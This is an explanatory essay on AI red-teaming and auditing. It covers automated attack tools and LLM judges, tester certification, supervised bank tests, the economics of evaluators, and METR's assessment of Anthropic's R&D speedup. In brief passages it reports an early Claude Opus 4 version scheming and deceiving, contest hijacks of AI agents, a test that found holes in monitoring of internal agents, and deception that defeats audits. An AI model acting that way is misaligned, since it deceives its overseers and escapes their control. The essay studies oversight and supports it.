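Tools for testing AI systems automate the same steps by sending attacks to the system, collecting the replies and grading them. Garak, a free tool from the chipmaker Nvidia, mainly sends stored attacks. Microsoft's PyRIT can also have a second AI model write an attack and revise it based on the reply. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test in which one model wrote questions for a chatbot and a classifier picked out tens of thousands of offensive answers.

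The hard part is grading the results. If a tester tries to get a shopping assistant to issue a refund, ordinary code can check the order database to see whether the money went out. XBOW's findings are reliable for the same reason. But no database records whether the assistant was insulting or gave dangerous medical advice. The crudest graders look for phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't", so they miss a reply that apologizes and then answers anyway. Most newer tools use another AI model to judge the reply.

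These judges also make mistakes. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) found that common grading methods overrated jailbreaks compared with human judgment. Many of the jailbreaks got the model to stop refusing but produced vague or useless answers. Judges can also miss harmful answers, for example when they are in code or in a language the judge handles badly.

When real failures are rare, even a small error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a tool sends 10,000 prompts and the assistant fails on 100. A judge that catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless replies will produce 90 true alarms and 198 false ones. Someone then has to read 288 transcripts, about two thirds of them false alarms, and the judge will still have missed ten real failures. If the attacking model also learns from the judge's scores, it may get better at triggering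 false alarms instead of real failures. A client who receives only the total of 288 "failures" is in much the same position as curl's team.

Automated testing is still worth buying, particularly for comparing versions of a system. Suppose an update raises an assistant's failure rate from 2% to 3%. With 100 prompts per version, chance alone could easily produce a difference that size. With 5,000 per version, the difference is about three times what chance would typically produce, so the developer can be fairly confident that the update made things worse. No client would pay people to type 10,000 prompts after every update. The judge doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it makes about the same mistakes on both versions. Its mistakes can differ if the new version writes very differently, so somebody should still read a sample of the responses.

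### Which work becomes scarce

The price of looking for familiar kinds of flaws, writing up the results and sorting out the obvious junk should keep falling. This may even improve the checkbox test. A buyer who would never pay for more than a weak test could soon get a fairly good one from an agent for the same money, though that won't make anyone fix the flaws the agent finds.

The shortage is currently worst in repair, though it varies with who owns the code. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Two recent versions of Chrome together fixed more than 1,000 flaws, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Large companies have engineers and can use AI to help write patches. Volunteer projects can get AI-written patches too, but a maintainer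 has to understand each change before taking responsibility for it, and many projects have only a few people who can do that.

Testing firms that charge by the day to search for flaws will probably have to charge for confirmed findings and help with repairs instead. For AI systems, where there may be no patch to write, the scarce people are those who can judge a model's answer, such as a virologist who can tell whether the instructions in it would work.

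## How the security industry tried to restore quality

Security firms and regulators tried to keep cheap tests from displacing good ones. They gave testers exams, assigned supervisors to some tests, and promised not to prosecute outsiders who looked for flaws in good faith. They rarely changed who chooses and pays the tester, although an experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that this matters a great deal.

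### Certifying testers

Britain relied heavily on certification. Under the government's CHECK scheme, only approved companies do the testing. According to the blog post *A Brief History of Penetration Testing*, the industry body CREST, which certifies both firms and individual testers, followed in 2006.

Since a written exam mostly tests memory, the more respected certificates also require a practical one. Candidates for CREST's senior certificates have to break into machines on a test network within a time limit. For the OSCP, a popular American certificate, candidates get almost 24 hours to attack a set of machines and another day to write the report. An exam like this is hard to pass without the necessary skills, but doing so is much easier if a colleague has described the network.

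In August 2020, files bearing the branding of NCC Group, a large British testing firm, appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* reports that the files concerned two CREST certificates, one for testing networks and one for testing web applications. Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* adds that 25 of about 400 files contained exam-related material, including "brain dumps" written after candidates had sat the exam.

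CREST appointed an investigator with no previous ties to the security industry, who interviewed 22 people in confidence. The investigator found that NCC Group employees and candidates had twice broken CREST's rules between 2012 and 2014. One employee had improperly discussed the exams, and another person had made notes based on them. CREST held the firm "vicariously responsible" and imposed new security and process requirements, but did not expel it.

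NCC Group (2021) stressed that there was no evidence it had known about the breaches or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. The lack of evidence does not show that none did, because the exams were at least six years old by then and anyone who had used the notes had good reason to keep quiet.

CREST was also in an awkward position to judge the case. Its chair, a director at NCC Group, stood aside, and a panel of the firm's industry peers, elected by CREST's members, considered the findings. CREST's president pointed out that all members pay the same fee, so CREST had no financial reason to favor a large one. But the panel members' own firms presumably prepared staff for the same exams, and a harsh ruling could have been used against those firms later. CREST kept the investigator's full report confidential, as Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST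 exam cheatsheet* (2021) reports, so outsiders couldn't check whether the penalty was fair.

Even a fairly run exam shows only what a tester can do, not how thorough a given test will be, since a client may pay for three days of work when ten are needed. Most of the people Knowles and colleagues interviewed praised accreditation, but no published study seems to compare how many flaws certified and uncertified testers find.

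AI evaluators began by setting terms for how tests are done. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, SecureBio and other research and testing organizations founded in December 2025, has issued a standard called AEF-1. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators disclose who they are, what they tested, their conflicts of interest, and any limits on their access or on what they may publish. They also choose their own methods and don't accept payment that depends on the result. An honest but unskilled evaluator could meet all these terms. Unlike a CREST certificate, though, the disclosures would let readers see that a test had been rushed or narrow.

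Brundage and colleagues also want to accredit individual auditors, with a basic qualification and extra ones for subjects such as biosecurity. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) suggest a safeguard from forensic science that would have helped CREST. Where feasible, the certifying body would mix test cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which were tests. Evaluators could not prepare for these tests from a colleague's notes, but someone would have to build convincing AI systems with known faults.

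Kalkar and colleagues say the criteria and institutions for certifying AI evaluators don't exist yet, but American states have started to legislate anyway. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations" (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The framework is voluntary, so no developer has to hire one of these organizations, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a registry of AI auditors.

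Illinois went further in July with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit starting in 2028. The auditors must be "competent" and financially independent of the developers. Kalkar and colleagues found that the law names no authority to decide who qualifies, so a developer might be able to argue that almost any consultancy does.

### Supervised attacks on banks

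A certified tester can still do a poor test if the client leaves out the weakest systems. Bank supervisors addressed this by taking part in the tests. The Bank of England launched a framework called CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. Both are for threat-led penetration tests, which imitate the methods of specific real attackers and are usually supervised by a regulator. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by authorities to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years.

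Under DORA, a test of a large bank goes roughly like this:

1. The authority tells the bank that a test is due. The bank sets up a small control team and keeps the test secret from its defenders.
2. The control team lists the functions the bank can't do without, such as payments, and the systems behind them. The authority has to approve this scope.
3. An outside intelligence firm studies which groups might attack the bank and how. The control team chooses at least three attack scenarios based on its report.
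4. The testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an employee's login, so they can test the defenses further in.
5. Testers and defenders go through the attack together. The bank writes a plan for fixing the weaknesses, and the authority certifies that the test followed the rules.

This makes several common shortcuts difficult. The bank can't quietly leave its payment system out, buy three days of testing or warn its defenders. The authority's staff follow the test as it happens, so they can notice if the testers aren't trying. The bank still chooses and pays the testers, but the most important banks can't use their own employees as testers.

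The Bank of England's anonymous summaries of CBEST results repeatedly list basic problems such as weak passwords, unpatched systems and poor monitoring. The tests therefore do find real weaknesses, even in institutions that spend heavily on security. It is harder to tell whether they make banks safer, because the same kinds of problems return and there is no comparison group. A full test can also take most of a year, so supervisors can use them on only a small number of important firms.

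Unlike bank supervisors, government AI institutes run tests themselves. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found problems that developers fixed before releasing their models. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Developers have given the institutes deeper access than most outsiders get, including access to some models' written reasoning.

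But a bank can't refuse a DORA test, while developers have mostly given the institutes access voluntarily. The institutes also work much faster, since outside evaluators seldom get a model more than a few weeks before launch. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to a count cited by Kalkar and colleagues, so a 12-week attack would be hard to fit in. Supervisors could use long tests for things that change slowly, such as a developer's protections against model theft, and short tests for each new model.

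The leg-up would also work well in AI red-teaming. An evaluator who can't get past a model's safeguards in two weeks could receive a version without them and find out what a more patient attacker might reach. Some developers already provide such versions.

The institutes also try to improve other people's tests. Their network, which covers nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance for outside evaluators (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026)). A Canadian contribution described by UK AISI argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but for withholding dangerous details such as biological test questions. Such guidance helps evaluators who want to do good work but has little effect on a developer that prefers a weak test.

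### Changing who picks and pays the tester

The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as most companies do with penetration testers. In a two-year experiment with the state regulator, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and left one group under the old system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

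For the other group, they changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to factories at random and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the readings, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest in the factories where the new rules applied. This suggests that the improvement came from the rules changing how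 auditors behaved, rather than from picking better auditors.

The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the factories' readings varied). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

This evidence is unusually strong, and it concerns buyers who want only a certificate, whose behavior better information can't fix. But the changes were introduced together, so nobody knows whether random assignment alone would have worked. The auditors were also measuring something simple. A second engineer who puts a probe in the same chimney can expect a similar reading, whereas two skilled testers can attack the same network and find different flaws.

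The result probably applies best to the quarterly scans that card companies require, because there are many similar shops, several competing scanning firms and a list of flaws that should make a shop fail. Banks could assign the scanners at random and plant fake shops among the real ones, much as Rahaman and colleagues did with one.

Occasional back-checks can be enough to deter poor testing. In the earlier invented example, a seller saved $25,000 by supplying a poor test. If getting caught would cost that seller $250,000 in future work, a 10% chance of getting caught cancels the gain. If a second tester recognizes poor work only half the time, rechecking 20% of the tests gives that 10% chance.

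For frontier AI, back-checking would be easier in one way, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the tested model for a second team. That team can rerun the first team's prompts and try harder ones. Random assignment would be more difficult because there are so few evaluators, and a team that specializes in testing for deception can't swap places with one that specializes in viruses. Gujarat's regulator also had pollution limits to enforce, so more accurate reports may change less in AI where a developer sets its own limits.

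Kalkar and colleagues propose a system close to Gujarat's. A law would make AI companies pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. It would pay for completed stages of work, with no bonus for a favorable result or for finding more failures. A company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills, but couldn't choose the replacement.

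Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests starting with voluntary contributions through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That could happen sooner, but a developer unhappy with its results might stop contributing. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research rather than choosing a payment model, and wanted progress by the end of 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier developers were still choosing and paying their own evaluators as of November.

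### Protecting people nobody hired

Some flaws come to light only because an outsider looked without being asked. In the United States, these outsiders risked prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must be testing only to find or fix a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product or service safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

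A rule or promise like this, which protects good-faith testers from legal action or loss of access, is called a safe harbor. The policy binds federal prosecutors but not state ones, so it would not have helped the two testers arrested in the Iowa courthouse. Companies can still sue, although many promise not to sue people who follow their disclosure rules. A later administration can also withdraw the policy. Its effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the researchers who would have stayed silent without it.

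AI researchers can also lose access to the systems they test. A security researcher can often buy a device and take it apart at home, but anyone testing a hosted model needs an account, which the developer can close. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists loss of access and legal threats among the risks of probing models. In 2024 the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt AI safety research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, largely because the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over access.

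*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre and others, had proposed that year that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its existing legal promise to some research on model safety.

Developers can fairly object that an automatic filter has to treat a researcher asking a model for help with a nerve agent the same way as a criminal, because their requests look identical. Researchers could register beforehand, but then the developer would decide who counts as a researcher. An independent body could vet researchers instead, or at least hear appeals from people whose accounts a developer has closed.

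Brundage and colleagues propose protecting both research and access for researchers who follow published rules, report problems responsibly and do not misuse sensitive data. In a dispute, researchers would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers could put most of this in their terms of service without waiting for a law.

Invited evaluators need protection as well. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that contracts for evaluators who work inside a developer cover legal protection and safe harbor. It also recommends rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to the company, and warns that too much developer control over their notes could undermine their independence.

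### A plan for auditing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, combines most of these remedies. It takes several lessons from penetration testing. Auditors should attack a system as well as read documents about it, and testers can think like attackers while helping the company fix what they find. Outside tests should add to a company's own security work without replacing it. Findings can stay private while the company fixes the problems, but should eventually become public so that others can learn from them.

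The paper also points out that if a tester breaks in easily, a real attacker with similar skills probably can too, but a hostile state with more time and money might still succeed where a tester fails.

These lessons are sensible, but most present penetration testing favorably. The paper says little about scans sold as penetration tests or clients who narrow the scope, although penetration testing has plenty of such problems to learn from. Its warnings about bad incentives come mainly from accounting and aviation. Arthur Andersen, for example, earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it before Enron collapsed in scandal.

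The paper's most useful proposal may be a common scale for how much an audit can establish. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost | Earliest feasible date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with queries to versions of one system and some internal documents | Hidden systems, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
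| AAL-2 | Months, with a partial view inside models, samples of logs and interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | 2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models, training data and safety decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several audit teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

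Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and the two later dates depended on large investments starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

Under this scale, a developer that says outsiders "audited" its new model would have to state the level of the audit. If the level was AAL-1, a reader could look it up and learn that the auditor took much of what the company said on trust. Penetration testing never had labels this clear, which made it easier to sell a scan as something better. But a lazy auditor can still put "AAL-2" on a report, so someone has to check that the audit met the level it claims.

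The paper therefore proposes a body to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The AI body would be a non-profit whose standards the government approves. It could accredit auditors, fine them and withdraw their credentials. It might also hire a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, which is essentially Gujarat's back-check. People from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of its board seats.

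The PCAOB's record suggests keeping expectations for inspection modest. Its inspectors have repeatedly criticized auditors for carelessness and for following procedures without looking for larger problems. Inspection hasn't ended checkbox auditing in accounting, but at least somebody regularly looks for it, whereas a company that buys a poor penetration test usually has nobody to tell it that the test was poor.

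Some of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which strict accreditation could protect from new competitors. The paper cites METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as an example of an early AAL-1 audit. Kalkar and colleagues, who also work for evaluation organizations, argue for extending outside evaluation to ordinary business uses of AI. Both papers would be more convincing if the evaluators had proposed something that would reduce their own business.

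### The price of higher standards

Strict rules can keep out good newcomers along with bad ones. Under DORA's detailed rules, an outside testing firm needs at least five references from similar work, which a new firm can't have. Independence rules create a similar barrier. In other kinds of auditing, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees may threaten its independence. A firm with equal-sized clients needs at least seven to stay under 15%, or ten to stay within 10%. A firm that works only for frontier developers would struggle to find that many. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators may need other kinds of work.

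The shortage of people makes every fix harder. In January 2026, the organizations that specialize in testing frontier AI for safety probably had only a few hundred full-time employees in total. Many of the best candidates have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Making them wait a long time before they may audit would reduce conflicts of interest, but also the number of auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose letting developers' recent employees do narrow technical work under an independent lead auditor, and training academics to fill some of the gap.

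Shared backgrounds can be a problem even when evaluators have no financial stake in the developers. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff often move in the same circles and think alike about AI risk. An exam written by that group would probably select more people who think the same way.

Standards also take years to write, but AI models change within months. A detailed list of required attacks would soon be out of date, and a vague instruction to be rigorous would be hard to enforce. Brundage and colleagues want lasting goals with methods that auditors can update. That is reasonable, but it leaves more to auditors' judgment, so who chooses them matters more.

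Random rechecks look like the best place to start, because nobody has to agree first on a perfect exam or method. If evaluators carried out 20 AAL-1 audits a year at $450,000 each, repeating two of them in full would add $900,000 to a bill of $9 million. The repeats would also take up the time of evaluators, who are scarce, but every firm would know that a competitor might soon recheck its work.

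## The commercial AI red-teaming market in 2026

A company that wants its AI product red-teamed can subscribe to a scanning tool, hire specialists for a few weeks, or pay a crowd of testers for the flaws they find. Frontier developers also arrange evaluations of whole models, sometimes by nonprofits that charge them nothing. Most of this market is a few years old, and larger companies have already bought many of the firms that make scanning tools.

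### What is for sale

Promptfoo is a typical scanning tool for AI products. Sacra, an investment-research firm, describes Promptfoo's business model as "open-core". The basic software is free and includes red-teaming up to a set number of attack prompts, while larger companies pay for a fuller platform. The free version can test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others, so an engineer can try it in an afternoon without purchasing approval.

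A human-led test costs more, and sellers seldom publish prices. They usually quote one after a call about scope, so a buyer has to speak to each firm to compare them. Even then, the buyer will mostly be comparing days of work, the same crude measure that buyers of penetration tests use.

| Service | Typical buyer | Duration | What the buyer gets | Published price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scanning | Companies building on AI models | Continuous, or at each update | List of failures and scores over time | Free up to a limit, then usually by quote |
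| Human-led product test | Companies with an assistant or agent | Usually days to weeks | Report of confirmed failures, sometimes a retest | Rarely any |
| Crowd testing | Frontier developers and large product companies | Weeks for a contest, open-ended for a bounty | Separate reports, or a large set of successful attacks | $250 to $50,000 per finding in OpenAI's safety programs, with platform fees by quote |
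| Frontier evaluation | A handful of developers | About three weeks to three months | Judgment about a model or the company's safeguards, often with a public summary | Nothing at METR, and an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit |

The last figure is Brundage and colleagues' estimate of what an AAL-1 audit should cost, not a seller's price.

Developers often buy several of these services for the same product. While Anthropic was building its Constitutional Classifiers, it ran a bounty through HackerOne and had Gray Swan, Haize Labs and the UK AI Security Institute attack other prototypes. Using several testers makes sense if they find different flaws, as they do in ordinary software. It also means no single firm is hard to replace.

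### Four firms

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. It builds simulated networks and lets models attack or defend them. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in funding led by the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. OpenAI and Anthropic have cited its work in the safety reports they publish with new models. Such tests have few possible customers, so the investors presumably expect Irregular, which also works on defenses, to sell to other companies too.

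Gray Swan, which came out of Carnegie Mellon University, sells an automated attack tool and a filter that blocks attacks. Contests in its Arena supply new attacks for both. In one 2025 contest, entrants made about 1.8 million attempts to hijack 22 AI agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times, a success rate of about 3%. This gave Gray Swan more working attacks than a small team could plausibly have written. Sponsors get attacks on their own models, and Gray Swan can use what it learns in later work. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and chairs its safety committee. Nothing suggests that this has changed a test result, but a bank's auditor would not be allowed to have a founder on the bank's board.

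Haize Labs, a New York startup, automates the search for inputs that make a model fail. It has also released software for building AI judges, which grade a model's answers. The judges may be the better business, since a company needs to grade its assistant's answers every day but may want red-teaming only a few times a year.

HackerOne is much older and larger than the other three. Its last announced major funding round raised $49 million in January 2022. Its clients paid hackers about $81 million in bounties in the year to mid-2025, mostly for ordinary software flaws. HackerOne can sell AI tests to existing clients relatively easily because it already has their contracts, a payment system and a list of willing hackers. Snap, which makes Snapchat, used it to test image-generating features. But someone who is good at finding flaws in websites isn't necessarily good at judging an AI's answers,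 so clients still have to ask which hackers will do the work.

### Who bought the toolmakers

Other companies have acquired most of the well-known firms that sold automated tests to businesses. The buyers announced all of these deals themselves.

| Firm | Buyer | Announced | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | Became part of Cisco AI Defense |
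| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | Became part of Prisma AIRS, its AI security platform |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | Became the basis of F5's AI filter and red-teaming tool |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | Joined Check Point's security platform |
| SPLX | Zscaler | November 2025 | Joined Zscaler's security platform |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | Going into OpenAI Frontier, while the free version continues |

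Deals involving AI companies are still a small part of the security business. They made up 13 of the 426 mergers and acquisitions SecurityWeek tracked in 2025, up from eight in 2024.

All the buyers except OpenAI are security companies that also sell products to block attacks on AI systems. A customer can test its system and buy a filter for the failures from the same company. This is convenient, and a filter improves faster when its makers can attack it. But the seller profits from a long list of alarming failures, whether or not they matter to the customer. It also has less reason to report failures that its filter can't stop, such as an assistant having permission to issue refunds it should never issue.

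Promptfoo differs because its new owner makes some of the models it tests. OpenAI announced the purchase on March 9, 2026, without giving a price, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Promptfoo had raised $23 million and was worth $86 million at its last funding round in July 2025, according to PitchBook figures in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI acquires Promptfoo to secure its AI agents*.

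Its number of customers is unclear. OpenAI says that more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies, or at least 125, trust the company's tools. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* puts the number at "30-plus" and also reports more than 125,000 developers. The larger Fortune 500 figure may include companies where a few engineers use the free version, while the smaller may count only more substantial customers.

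OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents. A company that buys agents there will be able to test them with OpenAI's own tool and keep the records for its auditors. OpenAI has good reason to find flaws that would embarrass it later, but much less reason to let its tool show that a competitor's model is safer.

The free version provides some protection against bias. Its license lets anyone read the code, copy it and continue the project separately, so researchers could notice if the attacks became weaker against OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't check the paid platform this way. A customer choosing between two developers' models would still be wise to use a tool that neither developer owns. Clients also lost an independent consultancy when Symantec bought @stake, but the conflict of interest was smaller because Symantec didn't make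 most of the software that @stake tested.

### Evaluators without an invoice

Two of the best-known evaluators of frontier models started as nonprofit projects. METR began inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit in 2023. It measures what AI agents can do on their own and reviews developers' arguments that their models are safe. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, not far below what HackerOne's clients paid hackers in a year.

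METR doesn't charge developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all worked with it on trial risk assessments, and METR says they have also given it access to models and free tokens (units of model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Donors could replace the tokens, but not access to a model that only its developer has.

Apollo Research, based in London, started in 2023 as a project sponsored by the nonprofit Rethink Priorities. It specializes in testing whether models deceive their operators or secretly pursue their own goals. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release that version because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further and published Apollo's advice in its report on the finished model. This is the kind of result a developer should want from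 an outside test. Publishing it was also unlikely to hurt Anthropic much, since the company could say that the problem was largely fixed.

Another reason for developers to invite evaluators in is to learn about flaws that their own staff missed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. These were close to traditional penetration tests, and engineers could fix what the testers found.

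A favorable outside opinion also helps a developer with customers and governments that don't trust its own claims. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

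Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a hard case under that rule, much as Arthur Andersen would have been at Enron. In December 2025 Accenture formed a business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. It is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it makes money by helping clients adopt the products it would be evaluating.

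### How a developer can influence a test

A developer can affect what an evaluator finds by deciding what the evaluator can see, even if it never asks for a favorable result. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. That access lets an evaluator look for signs that a model is hiding something, which even a skilled evaluator can't do with only the model's final answers.

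The developer can also refuse to be tested. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. That same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded outside evaluators. A developer may have sensible reasons for refusing one tester and inviting another, but if it chooses each time, the public can't assume that it picked the toughest one.

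Rushed testers tend to underestimate a model. In 2025, OpenAI gave METR access to its o3 model three weeks before release, and METR cautioned that it had little time for testing. Another month might have raised its estimate of what o3 could do, but was unlikely to lower it much. A developer that gives testers a model shortly before a fixed launch date will therefore tend to get a more reassuring result, even if it didn't intend to rush them.

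Evaluators also have an interest in being invited back. From March to November 2026, METR published seven pieces of work on Anthropic: two reviews of particular risks in Anthropic's August report, two reviews of earlier reports, a test of its monitoring, an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and the assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. An evaluator learns a lot from working with one company for so long, but it also has more to lose by annoying that company. METR wouldn't lose a fee over a harsh report, but it could lose the access that its donors are paying it to use.

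Publication rights can distort the evidence even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous, but each test has a 40% chance of missing the danger. The developer hires three evaluators who work independently, and their contracts let it choose which report to publish. The chance that at least one report is reassuring is:

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

So the developer will have a reassuring report to publish about 78% of the time, nearly twice as often as with a single test, without anyone having to write anything false. An evaluator can prevent this by insisting on the right to publish its findings, or at least to announce that a test took place.

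Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a report is nearly finished, the company should get a fixed opportunity to correct factual errors but no say in the conclusions. The company's board, and sometimes regulators, would see the full report, while the public could receive a summary or a redacted version. Few developers had agreed to terms like these when METR began its largest project at Anthropic that August.

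### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. If the speed-up is large, a developer could go from a manageable model to a dangerous one before outsiders notice. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and internal AI use. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time people, so the project took roughly half a person-year. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

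*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected but could turn down individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It did not use the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed, but not all. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

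Part of the evidence was a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. METR thought this might be because the benchmarks understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

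METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. In informal polls, staff said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these estimates little weight. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

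The published benchmark figures alone are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly triple. METR settled on about double partly because of other evidence, but Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, which METR said was "much more than would be ideal".

The contract let METR say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is far better than redacting without notice, and more than most penetration-testing contracts allow. But other experts still can't check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it. By contrast, METR reported that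 redactions in the spring's four-company exercise had removed almost nothing important to its conclusions.

### Were the redactions justified?

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on similar grounds but admitted they made METR's work harder to check.

The reason given for the redactions is plausible. A chart showing which research methods had sped up training would be valuable to competitors, and anyone worried about the pace of AI has reason to be uneasy about their getting it. METR has also had security problems. In 2026 attackers stole a key it used to access public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the same reason could be given for redacting information that was merely embarrassing or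 commercially useful, and only Anthropic and METR know what was redacted.

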